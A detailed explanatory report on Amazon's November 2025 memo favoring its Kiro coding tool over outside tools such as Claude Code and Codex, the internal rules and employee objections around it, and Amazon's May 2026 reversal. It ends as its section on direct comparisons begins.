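# Amazon's November 2025 memo favoring Kiro over outside AI coding tools, and its reversal in May 2026

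## Kiro, Claude Code and Amazon's stake in both

Amazon launched Kiro, an AI coding tool, in July 2025. That November, senior vice presidents Peter DeSantis and Dave Treadwell told staff in a memo that Kiro was now the recommended tool for AI-assisted development and that Amazon did not plan to support additional third-party tools, according to Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows*. Many engineers preferred Claude Code, a rival tool from Anthropic. In February 2026, Business Insider reported that about 1,500 employees had endorsed its formal adoption in one internal forum thread, a figure repeated in Slashdot's *Amazon Engineers Want Claude Code*. In May 2026, Amazon reversed course and opened both Claude Code and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to all corporate employees, according to Futurism's *Kiro Dreams of AI Sushi*.

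Kiro ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude models in November 2025, so the engineers who asked for Claude Code already had Claude but lacked Anthropic's software around it. The dispute was therefore about that software rather than whose AI was better, and how much the software matters is a technical question.

### What a coding agent does

A model is the trained AI system that generates text and code; Claude is one. By itself a model can only write a reply. An agent is an AI tool that takes a series of actions by itself, such as editing files or running commands. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* has a small example. A developer types "fix the failing tests", tests being short programs that check whether the rest of the code behaves as it should. The agent might then:

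1. run all the tests to see which ones fail
2. read the error messages
3. search the project for the code that the errors point to
4. read those files
5. edit them
6. run the tests again, and go back to step 2 if any still fail

The model does all of this through a second piece of software, the harness. At each step, the model receives text and returns text, which may include a request in a fixed format to open a file or run a command. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model receives next. It also gives the model its files, commands, instructions and permissions.

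Kiro's documentation describes how this loop works. The harness sends the model the developer's prompt, the conversation so far and the project's standing instructions. It checks each action the model requests against permission rules, runs those that pass, and returns the output to the model. This repeats until the task is done. When the conversation nears the limit of what the model can take in, the harness replaces the older part with a summary. Claude Code follows the same general steps, so the differences must come from how each harness carries them out.

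In the failing-tests example, the instruction "fix the tests" is incomplete, as Sebastian Raschka points out in *Components of A Coding Agent*. The model also needs to know which command runs the tests, and a good harness finds the project file that contains it. Claude Code loads such instructions from a file named CLAUDE.md, while Kiro uses "steering" files. A team that has spent months on its CLAUDE.md but never written steering files will get worse results from the same model in Kiro. Test output is also long, and one harness may trim it sensibly while another may let it crowd out more important parts of the conversation. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's summaries can lose detailed instructions from early in a session. Raschka thinks that much of what users take for the quality of a model is the quality of the text the harness gives it.

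The best evidence that this happens in practice comes from Amazon. Kiro's *One agent, every surface* describes three separate harnesses, built in three programming languages for the code editor, the command-line tool and the web version. They summarized long sessions differently, so a session could go differently depending on where the developer had started it. Their permission rules were also incompatible. A developer who wanted to keep the agent away from a file of passwords had to block each file-reading tool separately, and the agent could still read the file through any tool they missed. Amazon merged the three harnesses in 2026. The post promotes the merged version, so Amazon had every reason to emphasize the faults of the old ones, but the faults are specific, and they arose inside one company with the same models on offer. The separate harnesses also mean that "Kiro" was at least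 two different agents when the memo appeared.

Raschka thinks the leading models have become so similar that the harness can often decide which works better. He suspects, though he calls this speculation, that GLM-5, a model with freely downloadable weights, would roughly match OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in a comparable harness. He also says that some extra training of a model for a particular harness usually helps, and that OpenAI has kept separate versions of its models for Codex. Anthropic could train Claude for Claude Code because it makes both, but Amazon controlled only the harness.

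### Kiro's method

Kiro's distinctive feature is that it can write a specification before it writes code. *Introducing Kiro*, the July 2025 launch post by Swaminathan and Singh, contrasts this with "vibe coding", in which a developer prompts an AI repeatedly until an application seems to work. They objected that nobody records the assumptions the model makes along the way, which becomes a problem once the result has to serve as production code, which runs in live products and services.

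In one example, the developer of an online crafts shop types "Add a review system for products". Kiro first turns the prompt into requirements, which are short descriptions of what a user should be able to do (view, write, filter and rate reviews). Each requirement has conditions for counting it as done. Kiro's *Concepts*, a documentation page last updated two weeks before the memo became public, gives the sentence pattern for these conditions. "WHEN" introduces an event, and "THE SYSTEM SHALL" introduces the required response. A condition for the crafts shop might be "WHEN a customer submits a review without a rating, THE SYSTEM SHALL ask for one."

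Kiro then uses the requirements and the existing code to draft a technical design, which includes database tables, data-flow diagrams and the interfaces between components. It turns the design into a list of tasks, ordered by dependency and each linked to the requirement it serves. The agent writes code only after this planning, and the developer can start the tasks one at a time and inspect the changes after each. The requirements, design and tasks sit in three files, with a decision point between phases, so a developer can catch a wrong assumption before it reaches the code.

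Kiro also uses the requirements to test the code. *Kiro is generally available*, Swaminathan and Ilinca's post for the full release on November 17, 2025, introduced property-based tests. An ordinary test checks one case, such as whether car number 5 appears in a user's favorites after the user adds it. A property-based test takes the general rule, that any car any user adds to favorites appears there, and tries it on hundreds or thousands of random cases, including odd ones like usernames with special characters. Swaminathan and Ilinca note that passing these tests is evidence of correctness but not proof. The tests also check the code only against the written requirement, so if the requirement is wrong, the code can pass every test and still be wrong.

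This process suits a new feature better than the failing tests, where a developer may want one line changed and have little use for a design document. Amazon seems to agree, since Kiro's current documentation offers a shorter route that generates all three files without stopping for approval, for features the developer already understands well. Kiro and Claude Code also differ less than the marketing suggests. Kiro has a plain chat mode with no specification, and Claude Code has a planning mode that proposes a plan before editing anything. At the November 2025 release, the command-line version of Kiro could work from existing specifications but could not yet create them. An Amazon engineer using Kiro in the terminal, where Claude Code also runs, therefore lacked the main feature that set Kiro apart.

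### What Kiro replaced, and its models

Before Kiro, Amazon's main AI coding tool was Amazon Q Developer, an add-on to existing editors such as Visual Studio Code and JetBrains. It generated code, helped with debugging and answered questions in a chat window. Real Python's *Amazon Q Developer* also describes an agent in it that could plan and make changes across several files. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing arm, said in its *Amazon Q Developer end-of-support announcement* that developers needed AI that took in a whole project, including its architecture and requirements, and that this called for a purpose-built environment.

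Amazon replaced Q Developer with Kiro gradually. It accepted new Q Developer customers until May 15, 2026, and support for the editor add-ons runs until April 30, 2027. Amazon was still selling Q Developer to outside customers when DeSantis and Treadwell recommended Kiro to staff. It renamed the Q Developer command-line tool Kiro CLI.

In November 2025, Kiro's command-line version offered two named models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and "Auto", a setting that picks a model for each task. Amazon added Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model, on November 24. Ijaz's *Introducing Opus 4.5 in Kiro* noted that it was not yet available to people who signed in through AWS IAM Identity Center, the service organizations use to manage staff accounts. They got it on December 12. Every named model on Kiro's *Model selection* page from that December is a Claude model.

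Kiro and Claude Code may not always have run on the same AI. According to the same page, Kiro's default setting was Auto, and Amazon promised results from it at the level of Claude Sonnet 4, an older model than Sonnet 4.5. A task that cost 10 credits on Auto cost 13 on Sonnet 4.5 and 22 on Opus 4.5. A developer who never changed the setting could therefore have compared Claude Code on a newer Claude model with Kiro on an older one and attributed the whole difference to the tool. These were the terms for customers, and Amazon may have given its own engineers a different setup.

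Kiro now offers a much wider choice of models. As of late November 2026, it lists 24 named models, 14 of them from Anthropic. The rest include xAI's Grok 4.7, several Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek 3.2, and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the first OpenAI models in Kiro.

### Amazon's position when the memo appeared

Amazon had four commercial interests in this market in November 2025, and they pulled in different directions.

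Amazon sold both Kiro and access to Claude. Kiro had just left preview, and AWS said over 250,000 developers had taken it up since July. Amazon sold access to Claude through Bedrock, the AWS service that lets customers use AI models from several companies. On November 24, the day before the memo became public, AWS added Opus 4.5 to Bedrock and recommended it for professional software engineering (*Claude Opus 4.5 now available in Amazon Bedrock*, 2025). Amazon had also invested about $8 billion in Anthropic, and it had a seven-year, $38 billion contract to supply OpenAI with cloud computing, or about $5.4 billion a year if the spending is even. Reuters reported the $8 billion and $38 billion figures alongside the memo.

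Amazon owned part of Anthropic and would share in its growth. OpenAI was a customer that paid Amazon for computing whether or not anyone at Amazon used Codex. Amazon therefore didn't lose everything when a developer chose Claude Code or Codex over Kiro, and a customer who switched to Claude Code might even keep paying Amazon for Claude through Bedrock. But Amazon stood to lose the harness, meaning both the subscription and the place where developers spend their day and someone decides which model to use. Amazon was using Kiro to compete for that business, and Reuters noted that the company was also fighting a reputation for trailing its rivals in AI tools.

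### Using one's own product first

Software companies often have their own staff use a product before or alongside customers, a practice called dogfooding. DeSantis and Treadwell gave the usual reason for it in the memo, saying that Amazon's developers shape the company's tools and that it uses their feedback to improve them. This is a reasonable argument for a four-month-old product. Amazon's engineers work on large, old systems that few outside testers have, and they can talk directly to the team that builds Kiro. Amazon also has a sales motive, since customers like to hear that a vendor relies on what it sells.

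Amazon's engineers bear the consequences if Kiro is the worse product. *Amazon is determined to use AI for everything* (Bansal, 2026) cites a New York software developer at Amazon, identified as Dina, who said that Kiro often produced flawed code that she had to correct or throw away, and that she and many of her colleagues did not feel it made them much faster. This is one person's account, and it does not settle whether Claude Code would have served her better, because flawed code can come from the model as easily as from the harness, and the two tools used largely the same models.

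Favoring Kiro to help sell it could also backfire, because Amazon sold Claude Code too. Internal guidance required teams to get formal approval before using outside AI tools for production code, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Engineers Revolt Over AI Tool Restrictions*. Some employees whose job was to promote Claude Code to Bedrock customers could not freely use it in their own work. One of them predicted, in a comment quoted by Futurism, that customers would ask why they should trust a tool Amazon had not approved for its own use.

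A less obvious drawback of approving only one tool is that employees' feedback becomes less informative. If they can't choose among tools, their use of the approved one is little evidence that they like it. They will still report its bugs, but over time they lose the experience they would need to say what a competitor does better. Amazon did not go that far in November 2025, since the memo let teams keep the outside tools they already used.

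## What the November 2025 memo and the rules around it said

DeSantis and Treadwell posted their memo on Amazon's internal news site. Reuters saw it and quoted four sentences, totaling fewer than 70 words, and an Amazon spokesperson confirmed the memo. Later articles quote all or part of the same sentences. Several describe an order or a ban, but the quoted sentences are not that strong. Amazon did restrict outside tools through other rules, and its rule on Codex amounted to a ban, but that rule predated the memo.

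DeSantis was senior vice president of AWS utility computing, and Treadwell was senior vice president of eCommerce Foundation. One signer therefore came from the cloud business, which sells Kiro, and the other from the retail side, which has its own engineers to equip. This makes the memo a little harder to dismiss as one division promoting its product to the rest of the company.

### The four sentences

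The executives introduced Kiro with the words "We're making Kiro our recommended AI-native development tool for Amazon." Formally, this sentence left engineers free to use other tools. But the recommendation carried weight because it came from two senior vice presidents, and more because Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, a target described in Telecomlive's *Amazon wants 80% of its developers to use AI for coding*.

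"AI-native" probably means a tool built around AI from the start rather than added to an older editor. If so, DeSantis and Treadwell were also steering staff away from Amazon's own Q Developer.

In the memo's one sentence on outside tools, Amazon said it would "continue to support existing tools in use today" but did "not plan to support additional third party, AI development tools." The quoted text does not define "support". In a large company, it can mean paying for licenses, connecting a tool to the internal code storage and login systems, and helping people when it breaks. Amazon could allow a tool without doing any of this, though the tool might be nearly useless to engineers who could not connect it to the code they work on. "Support" can also simply mean "allow", in which case the sentence rules out new outside tools altogether.

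The phrase "existing tools in use today" is also vague. It could cover tools in use anywhere at Amazon, or only those a given team already uses. If one team had used Claude Code since the summer, another team could start using it in December under the first reading but not the second. Reuters quotes no list of tools that would settle this.

The words "do not plan" express an intention, which executives can change without repealing a rule. Amazon changed its plan in May 2026.

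In the other two sentences, DeSantis and Treadwell asked engineers for help and feedback to make "these experiences truly exceptional", and so came close to admitting that Kiro was not exceptional yet. That goal is the only reason for the policy that Reuters quotes. None of the four sentences mentions security, legal risk or the price of outside tools.

### How a recommendation became a ban

Reuters wrote that Amazon "suggested" its engineers avoid outside tools, and that the guidance "would seem to preclude" Codex, Claude Code and Cursor. The second statement is Reuters' inference, and the sentences it quotes don't name any of the three tools.

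The inference is stronger for some tools than for others. Amazon had already labeled Codex "Do Not Use" in October, so engineers had to avoid it regardless of what DeSantis and Treadwell wrote. Claude Code had briefly carried the same label. If some teams were using it openly in November, it was an existing tool, and the memo would have protected their use of it. Reuters does not report Cursor's standing inside Amazon, so it is unclear whether the inference holds for Cursor.

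Later accounts dropped the memo's hedged wording. The People Matters headline, *Amazon memo reveals push for employees to use only Kiro*, includes "only", a word that does not appear in the quoted sentences of the memo. The article reports that the memo told engineers to stop adopting new outside tools and that Amazon would approve no more of them. People Matters turned DeSantis and Treadwell's statement about what the company would support into an instruction about what engineers could do. The line about approval is also hard to reconcile with Amazon's later statement that teams could apply for exceptions.

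Telecomlive quotes only the second half of the sentence on outside tools and capitalizes the first word, as if the sentence were complete. This changes the meaning by omitting Amazon's promise to keep supporting the tools already in use.

Better-informed readers also used the word "ban". In May 2026, Orosz (2026) wrote in *The Pulse*, a software industry newsletter, that Amazon had banned other AI coding tools to improve Kiro and had now lifted the ban. This misdescribes the memo's quoted text, which allowed existing tools to remain. It is closer to the experience of an engineer who wanted to use Claude Code for production code and had no approval to do so.

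Futurism's *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool*, by Tangermann, traces the limits on Claude Code to the November memo, but the sentences it quotes mention neither Claude Code nor production code. Tangermann may have confused the memo with separate internal guidance that Business Insider described in February 2026. Telecomlive's *Amazon does not allow employees to use the AI tool*, which relays the Business Insider article, dates that guidance to 2025, the same year as the memo, and says it told employees to rely on Kiro instead of outside tools Amazon had not approved. The guidance and the memo could therefore be the same document. If they are, the memo was stricter than Reuters' quotations suggest, and Tangermann is right.

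The headline of that Telecomlive article also overstates the restriction. It describes an outright ban by Amazon, but the article's first sentence limits the ban to production work without formal approval.

### The other rules, in order of date

Amazon restricted outside AI tools well before it had Kiro to promote. According to internal memos obtained by Business Insider, Amazon told employees not to use outside generative AI tools such as ChatGPT for confidential work, or to share confidential company, customer or employee data with them (Business Today, 2024).

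This older rule matters more for coding agents than for chatbots, because a person using ChatGPT decides what to paste in, while a coding agent chooses which files to open and sends their contents to the model. It is unclear whether the 2024 rule was still in force when the memo appeared. If it was, an engineer who used Claude Code on Amazon's private code, with the model running on Anthropic's servers, would probably have broken it. Running the model through Bedrock removes much of this concern by keeping the traffic within AWS.

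In October 2025, Amazon changed its guidance on Codex to "Do Not Use" after assessing the tool for roughly six months. Reuters, which learned this from another internal memo, gives neither Amazon's reasons nor its findings. The assessment must have begun around April, before Kiro was on the market, which suggests that Amazon was doing more than reacting to a competitor. But the decision came three months after Kiro's launch and one month before Amazon recommended Kiro to everyone, so the timing also fits a commercial motive.

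Amazon also labeled Claude Code "Do Not Use" and removed the label after a reporter asked about it. Reuters does not say when the label was applied. The reporter's inquiry seems to have prompted the removal, although Amazon may have been about to correct a mistake anyway. Either way, the removal is some evidence against a serious security finding, because a company that had found Claude Code unsafe would have had good reason to keep the label and explain it to the reporter. Going by the published accounts, Claude Code was then no longer forbidden, but it was not cleared for every use either.

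The rule that mattered most to engineers required formal approval to use outside tools in production code. It became public in February 2026. TechRepublic, citing the Business Insider article, reported that the rule also covered live products, so it may apply to more than writing code. For example, it might cover an agent that changes a setting on a running service without writing any production code. TechRepublic describes the rule as a tightening but doesn't give the earlier version or the date of the change, so it is uncertain whether the rule came before, with or after the memo.

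Employees also objected to changes in Amazon's internal guidance. According to dev.ua's *Amazon engineers are outraged*, which closely follows the Business Insider article, internal guidance and memos had at one time described Claude Code as having passed security and legal review for use on work projects. Employees said Amazon later altered this wording and then removed it. Business Insider obtained documents with the earlier wording, but the evidence for its removal comes from employees' accounts.

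Amazon could have had several reasons for removing the sentence. Its reviewers may have found a new problem. They may have cleared Claude Code only for limited uses, and someone corrected a misleading sentence. Or the review may still have been valid, but Amazon no longer wanted to advertise it while promoting Kiro. TechRepublic puts security and compliance at the center of Amazon's position. If Claude Code passed review and had not changed, security is a weak reason for holding it back in particular. It could still be a reason to require approval for every outside tool before it is used on production code, because a review for "work projects" may have set a lower bar than production code requires.

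### Amazon's account

In February 2026, Amazon said it had no explicit ban on Claude Code but applied stricter requirements to production use, according to Slashdot's summary. A spokesperson added that employees could seek exceptions, according to dev.ua, and repeated the memo's sentence about existing and additional tools almost unchanged, so the November policy was still in force three months later. The spokesperson said Amazon favored Kiro because it made development faster and the company wanted all its employees to benefit.

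The denial is accurate in the narrow sense that a rule requiring approval is not a ban if people can get approval. In practice, the rule could have been anything from a formality to a ban for most purposes, depending on how often and how quickly Amazon approved requests. Amazon gave no figures for either. The roughly 1,500 endorsements for adopting Claude Code show that many employees disliked the arrangement, but not how many had applied and been refused.

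Amazon's statement also covered only Claude Code. It would be hard to make the same statement about Codex, which engineers had been told not to use.

Microsoft, which sells its own coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, took a different approach. It asked its engineers to test Claude Code alongside Copilot and report how the two performed, according to Telecomlive. The engineers could help improve Copilot by comparing it with a competitor. DeSantis and Treadwell gave the need for feedback on Kiro as the reason for Amazon's policy, but getting that feedback did not by itself require limits on Claude Code.

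### Four cases under the rules

The hypothetical cases below show how the rules would have applied to particular engineers in early 2026, when the memo, the Codex label and the approval rule were all in force.

#### A prototype in Claude Code

The rules probably allowed an engineer to use an outside AI coding tool for a two-day test of an idea for sorting customer returns, if the data was made up. The approval rule covered production code and live products, Amazon had removed the "Do Not Use" label, and the memo only recommended Kiro. If the engineer used real customer records, the 2024 rule on confidential data could forbid the test, depending on where the model ran.

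Amazon said its stricter requirements applied to tools used for production code. If a prototype written with Claude Code worked and a manager wanted to ship it, it would become production code. The engineer might then have to seek approval after the fact or rewrite the program with Kiro, but neither Amazon's statements nor the news coverage explains which. A cautious engineer would have used Kiro from the start, so the rule could also discourage engineers from using outside tools for prototypes that might later ship.

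There is also some evidence that permission to use a tool was not enough. One of the engineers selling Claude Code to Bedrock customers complained that it had no official support internally, and wanted to use it, demonstrate it and build with it. A customer demonstration is not obviously production code, so either managers applied the rule more broadly than its wording, or the lack of support was itself an obstacle.

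#### Production code in Claude Code

Before an engineer could use Claude Code to fix a bug in, for example, the software that calculates delivery dates, the team needed formal approval. The published accounts do not specify who granted approval, what the criteria were, or whether one approval covered a single project or the whole team permanently.

A team that had been using Claude Code on such software before November 2025 faced another problem. The memo said Amazon would continue to support existing tools, but the approval rule required clearance to use outside tools for production code, and no account mentions an exemption for teams already using one. The two are consistent if "support" meant keeping the tool available for uses that needed no approval, but they conflict if the team had understood the memo as permission to carry on as before.

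#### Codex

The rules were clearest for Codex. Amazon had labeled it "Do Not Use", and nothing in Reuters' account limits that label to production code, so an engineer should have assumed that it covered prototypes too. Some employees had presumably used Codex during the six-month assessment, but it would be hard to count it among the existing tools Amazon had promised to support, because Amazon had told staff to stop using it a month before the memo.

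It is less clear whether a team could have asked for an exception. The spokesperson described the procedure while answering questions about Claude Code, and the procedure may have applied only to tools Amazon had not already rejected.

#### A newly released outside tool

In January 2026, a team would have needed approval to use a startup's new coding agent for production code. Whether it could use the agent for a prototype depends on how Amazon treated tools it had never assessed. The "Do Not Use" label suggests that Amazon judged tools one at a time, but a tool without a label could have been allowed until Amazon objected or off limits until Amazon cleared it. The 2025 guidance steered employees away from tools Amazon had not approved, which favors the stricter reading, at least for production work.

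The memo affected this engineer more than the other three. Amazon had said it did not plan to support additional tools, so its reviewers had little reason to assess the new one. If they had assessed it, and had taken as long as they did with Codex, the engineer would have had an answer in July.

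## What Amazon employees wrote about the policy

In June 2025, a month before Kiro's launch, Amazon employees were asking for Cursor, an AI code editor from a startup. Amazon was in talks to adopt it, according to Business Insider's *Amazon is in talks to roll out AI coding assistant Cursor internally*. An HR manager was optimistic but said the outcome depended on meeting Amazon's "high security bar". One employee thought it "very cool that Amazon isn't scared to let us use it", given that the company had several competing tools of its own, including Q and Cedric. A Slack channel for Cursor was also drawing a lot of interest.

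None of this shows that Amazon was close to a decision. An HR manager probably doesn't decide whether a coding tool passes a security review, and people join Slack channels to follow news as well as to make requests. Reuters repeated Business Insider's report but said it had not verified it.

There seems to be no public account of how the talks ended. The last trace of them is from November, when Reuters inferred that the memo would seem to preclude Cursor. Going by Tangermann's account, the May 2026 announcement allowing outside tools mentioned Claude Code and Codex but not Cursor. The talks therefore probably failed, or led to limited use at most.

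Employees asked for Cursor in June 2025, before Amazon had released Kiro, so they could not have been reacting to Kiro. This makes the later complaints about Kiro harder to interpret. Engineers want to use the tools that engineers elsewhere are talking about, and that probably explains some of the demand for Claude Code as well.

### The 1,500 endorsements

In February 2026, a Business Insider article based on internal messages made public the thread in which about 1,500 employees endorsed Claude Code. TechRepublic said the employees supported "a call" for formal adoption, and its headline referred to a "revolt".

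The published accounts do not explain what an endorsement in the forum thread involved, but it was probably a click under someone else's post, and endorsing is a much smaller act than revolting. Some of the people who clicked may have wanted "formal adoption" to mean permission to use Claude Code, while others may have wanted practical support for it.

In the same period, Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, a staff campaign group, published an open letter with 1,039 signatories, listing their job titles and the parts of Amazon they worked in. The signatories supported a text about Amazon's approach to AI in general, so the letter cannot be added to the endorsements as further evidence of demand for Claude Code.

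Amazon does not seem to have published a count of its software engineers, so it is hard to say what share of them the 1,500 represent. The nearest figure is Bansal's estimate, in the Guardian, of roughly 350,000 corporate employees before recent layoffs of 30,000. Before or after the layoffs, 1,500 is less than half a percent of corporate employees, but this understates the share of engineers, since most corporate staff do not write software. As hypothetical examples, 1,500 would be about 4% of 35,000 engineers or about 2% of 70,000. Some of the people who endorsed the thread may not have been engineers.

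The 1,500 employees who endorsed the thread are better read as a minimum count of its supporters. Many engineers would never have seen it, and others may have agreed without wanting their names attached to a complaint about company policy. That is a lot of endorsements for one thread about a software tool, but it doesn't show what other employees thought, so the small share doesn't mean that few engineers wanted Claude Code.

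The individual messages are weaker evidence of general opinion than the count, because a reporter chose them from a longer discussion and people who are content with a tool seldom start a thread to say so. Amazon's publicity has the opposite bias, since it features satisfied users. In August 2026, HR chief Beth Galetti described on Amazon's site how she used Kiro on a flight to Seattle to build an app for an internal competition, after 25 years away from coding. Her account is believable, but such an app is very different from the code that Amazon's engineers maintain.

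The messages are more useful for the arguments in them, which can be tested without knowing how many people agreed.

### The sellers' objection

Engineers who help sell Bedrock objected to promoting Claude Code when they could not freely use it themselves. According to dev.ua, one wrote that Amazon had directed staff to get as many customers as possible to use Claude Code through Bedrock. Their objection was partly about trust, because customers would wonder about the restriction, and partly about skill, because an engineer who rarely uses a tool will demonstrate it badly.

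The trust problem was worse than employees described in their messages, because customers could read detailed advice on deploying Claude Code safely. HKU SPACE's *Claude Code deployment patterns and best practices with Amazon Bedrock* (2025), apparently a repost of an AWS guide, dates from five days before the memo became public. In one setup it describes, a developer signs in with a company account and receives temporary credentials, and Claude Code sends its requests to Bedrock. The company doesn't have to hand out API keys, the long-lived passwords that programs use, but it can't monitor individual users in as much detail. A customer who had followed this advice could reasonably ask why Amazon's own engineers needed special approval.

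A seller could have answered that the guide deals with access to the tool, and that a company can be satisfied about access and still worry about the code an agent writes. Amazon could have said that it holds its code to a higher standard because other companies depend on the services it runs. But a bank considering Claude Code would probably feel the same way about its own code, and might decide to wait too.

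Customers know that Bedrock is a marketplace, and few would expect Amazon's engineers to use everything sold there. Claude Code was an awkward case because Amazon sold a direct competitor, Kiro, and had told staff to prefer Kiro.

The published messages do not mention any customer who refused to buy. The employee quoted was predicting what customers would ask, and Amazon's sales staff had their own reasons for wanting the tool, since the company expected them to sell it. The concern that staff would lack the skill to demonstrate the tool is easier to accept without such evidence, because it is hard to learn to demonstrate a coding agent well from its documentation alone.

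Even if the objection is right, it justifies a fairly small change. Amazon could have addressed most of it by giving Bedrock's sales engineers full access to Claude Code for demonstrations and practice, while keeping the approval rule for production code for everyone else. A persistent customer could still have asked about that rule.

### The productivity argument

Other engineers argued that Claude Code was far better than Kiro and that imposing the weaker tool would slow development. Direct comparisons of the two tools could test whether Claude Code performs better. Even if it does, the argument still needs an estimate of how much time Amazon was losing, and the published messages don't include one.

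The loss could be smaller than the difference between the tools suggests. Suppose an engineer spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week on work that a coding agent can speed up, and Claude Code does that work in 20% less time than Kiro. The engineer saves two hours, or 5% of the week. Across tens of thousands of engineers, 5% would still be worth far more than most software licenses cost. The argument therefore holds even if the difference is modest, but it fails if there is no difference, so it depends heavily on the engineers' impressions.

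Impressions of how much time an AI tool saves can be badly wrong. Denny, a software engineer in Amazon's retail business whom Bansal interviewed under that name, heard from a teammate that an internal AI agent had saved him about a week of work on a feature. Denny then found dozens of comments in the code review from colleagues pointing out basic problems. The teammate may well have finished his part a week early, but other people spent time on the corrections. An engineer who feels faster with Claude Code or an Amazon executive impressed by Kiro could be making the same mistake.

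Amazon's reply does not settle the matter either. The spokesperson who said that Kiro made development faster also told Business Insider that Kiro's customer base was growing quickly. The statement, as reported, included no measurements or baseline for comparison. If the baseline was working without AI, or with Amazon's older tools, the spokesperson and the engineers could both be right, because Kiro could make an engineer faster than before but still slower than a colleague using Claude Code. Customer growth shows that Kiro was selling, but not that it was the best tool for Amazon's staff.

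The spokesperson also pointed to Amazon's strong partnership with Anthropic, but the engineers' complaint was about access to Anthropic's tool. If anything, the partnership supports the engineers' case. By February 2026, dev.ua put Amazon's stake in Anthropic at more than $60 billion, and Anthropic had committed to using at least a million of Amazon's Trainium AI chips. Amazon would not normally deal on that scale with a company it considered careless about security, so general distrust of Anthropic is an unlikely reason for the restrictions.

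### The coercion argument

One employee wrote that if Kiro could not keep up with its competitors, it would have no real value and Amazon could keep it going only by making people use it.

Amazon's engineers may have had more choice than it seems. The memo only recommended Kiro, and a company spokesperson, Montana MacLachlan, told Bansal, "We don't mandate teams use AI tools."

Employees still described strong pressure to use AI. Managers had a dashboard that showed which AI tools their staff used and how often. Sarah, a software engineer, said her team's principal engineer checked a usage dashboard every day. Lisa, a supply chain engineer, said the template for promotion documents now asked how the candidate had used AI. MacLachlan replied that Amazon does not instruct managers to consider AI use in evaluations. Both accounts can be true, because a manager can read the candidate's answer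 without being told to consider it.

Some employees responded by inflating their AI usage figures. Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026) described staff who ran unnecessary tasks through MeshClaw, an in-house tool for creating agents, to raise their token counts. 404 Media's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard after employees cheated* reported that others admitted cheating on an internal usage leaderboard.

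Most of this was pressure to use AI, and much of it had nothing to do with Kiro. But combined with the limits on outside tools, it would have made Kiro hard to avoid for an engineer whose manager expected to see AI use and who had no approval to use Claude Code on production code. "Coercion" is a strong word for this, but the employee was right that usage under these conditions is weak evidence of preference.

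The rest of the argument goes too far. Amazon could pressure its own staff to use Kiro, but not the outside developers who had taken it up. Some of them surely tried it once and left, but others must have found it useful. Pressure to use a tool is also not evidence that the tool is bad, since companies require staff to use good software too, often because supporting one product is cheaper than supporting five.

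Ifeoma Ajunwa, who directs the AI and Future of Work Program at Emory University, told Bansal that forcing tools on employees usually backfires because they generally know better than managers what helps them work. A commenter under Slashdot's summary gave an example, claiming to have worked at Amazon Games when staff had to use Lumberyard, Amazon's own game engine, instead of established ones. The commenter challenged readers to name a game Amazon released in those years. Nobody can check the claim, and games fail for many reasons besides the engine.

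Amazon has since moved closer to the critics in principle. In October 2026 it revised its role guideline for software engineers. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) stressed that the outcome matters most, not which tools an engineer uses. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) described the change as putting results for customers above the amount of AI used. The revision came five months after Amazon opened up access to Claude Code and Codex. The guideline covers what Amazon expects of engineers, so it would not by itself have given anyone access to an outside tool.

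### Complaints about Kiro and complaints about AI

Later accounts from Amazon staff often criticize the company's AI tools, but much of what they say does not support the case for Claude Code. Bansal's Guardian article appeared on March 11, 2026, a month after the thread became public. She interviewed more than half a dozen current and former corporate employees, who spoke anonymously because they feared reprisals. Only Dina, the New York developer who had to fix Kiro's code, complained about Kiro by name. Amazon laid her off a few days after she spoke to the Guardian, so the layoff cannot explain her criticism.

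The others mostly objected to how Amazon was pushing AI. Lisa found AI tools helpful in about one attempt in three, and checking the results could take longer than doing the work herself. She complained that Amazon wanted everyone to use the tools daily, whether or not they suited the problem, but she did not blame the tools themselves. Sarah had to write detailed procedures for the AI to follow, and felt that she was training her replacement. She was early in her career and worried that she was learning less. Access to Claude Code would have done little for either of them, and nobody quoted in the article asks for it.

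Denny was one of several employees who said they had too many AI tools to try. Many were half-finished products of internal hackathons, and he had to vet them and then answer surveys about them. Claude Code is far more mature than a hackathon project, but an engineer in Denny's position might reasonably have preferred one tool that worked to a longer list.

MacLachlan replied that the "vast majority" of teams were getting a lot of value from their AI tools. Bansal's interviews can't refute that, since a handful of people who agreed to speak anonymously to a newspaper are not a representative sample of Amazon's staff. But Amazon gave no survey results to support the claim, although its daily questionnaire asked employees about their AI use.

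The most direct mockery of Kiro became public after the reversal. *Sloppenheimer* (Maiberg, 2026), published on June 9 by the technology news site 404 Media, described a Slack channel called #actual-aws-memes. In one meme, a jet with Kiro's ghost logo takes off with the words "Now I have everything I need", leaving a group of people on the tarmac. In another, Kiro confirms that it has "the full picture" beside an iceberg that is mostly under water. Maiberg redrew the memes to protect the people who had shared them.

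Both jokes are about an agent that starts work before it understands the problem. The memes are good evidence that this annoyed people, but the fault could lie in the model rather than in Kiro, so Claude Code might have annoyed them just as much.

An employee who self-described as an AI hater told Maiberg that the channel was a place to blow off steam and so "skews negative", but still saw a range of opinion in it. The employee said most of the memes came from people pleased to be using Claude Code instead of Kiro, earnest Kiro users frustrated by its limits, or people annoyed with company policy. The first group is the clearest sign in this later testimony that some engineers preferred Claude Code to Kiro. The second suggests that some of the people who complained about Kiro were using it willingly.

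Another employee traced the first memes mocking AI to the winter of 2024–25, when leaders began to push AI hard. That was at least half a year before Kiro's launch. The meme that gave Maiberg's article its title shows the face of J. Robert Oppenheimer, as played by Cillian Murphy, surrounded by the logos of AI coding tools, including Claude Code and Kiro.

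## Tests and surveys comparing Kiro with Claude Code

The engineers who asked for Claude Code said it was far better than Kiro. Only one published test seems to have run both tools on the same model, and Claude Code did better. But it covered only ten small web applications, reported no margin of error, and came out in June 2026, after Amazon had reversed its policy. Larger experiments with other harnesses suggest that changing the harness usually moves a capable model's score by only a few points.

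### Direct comparisons

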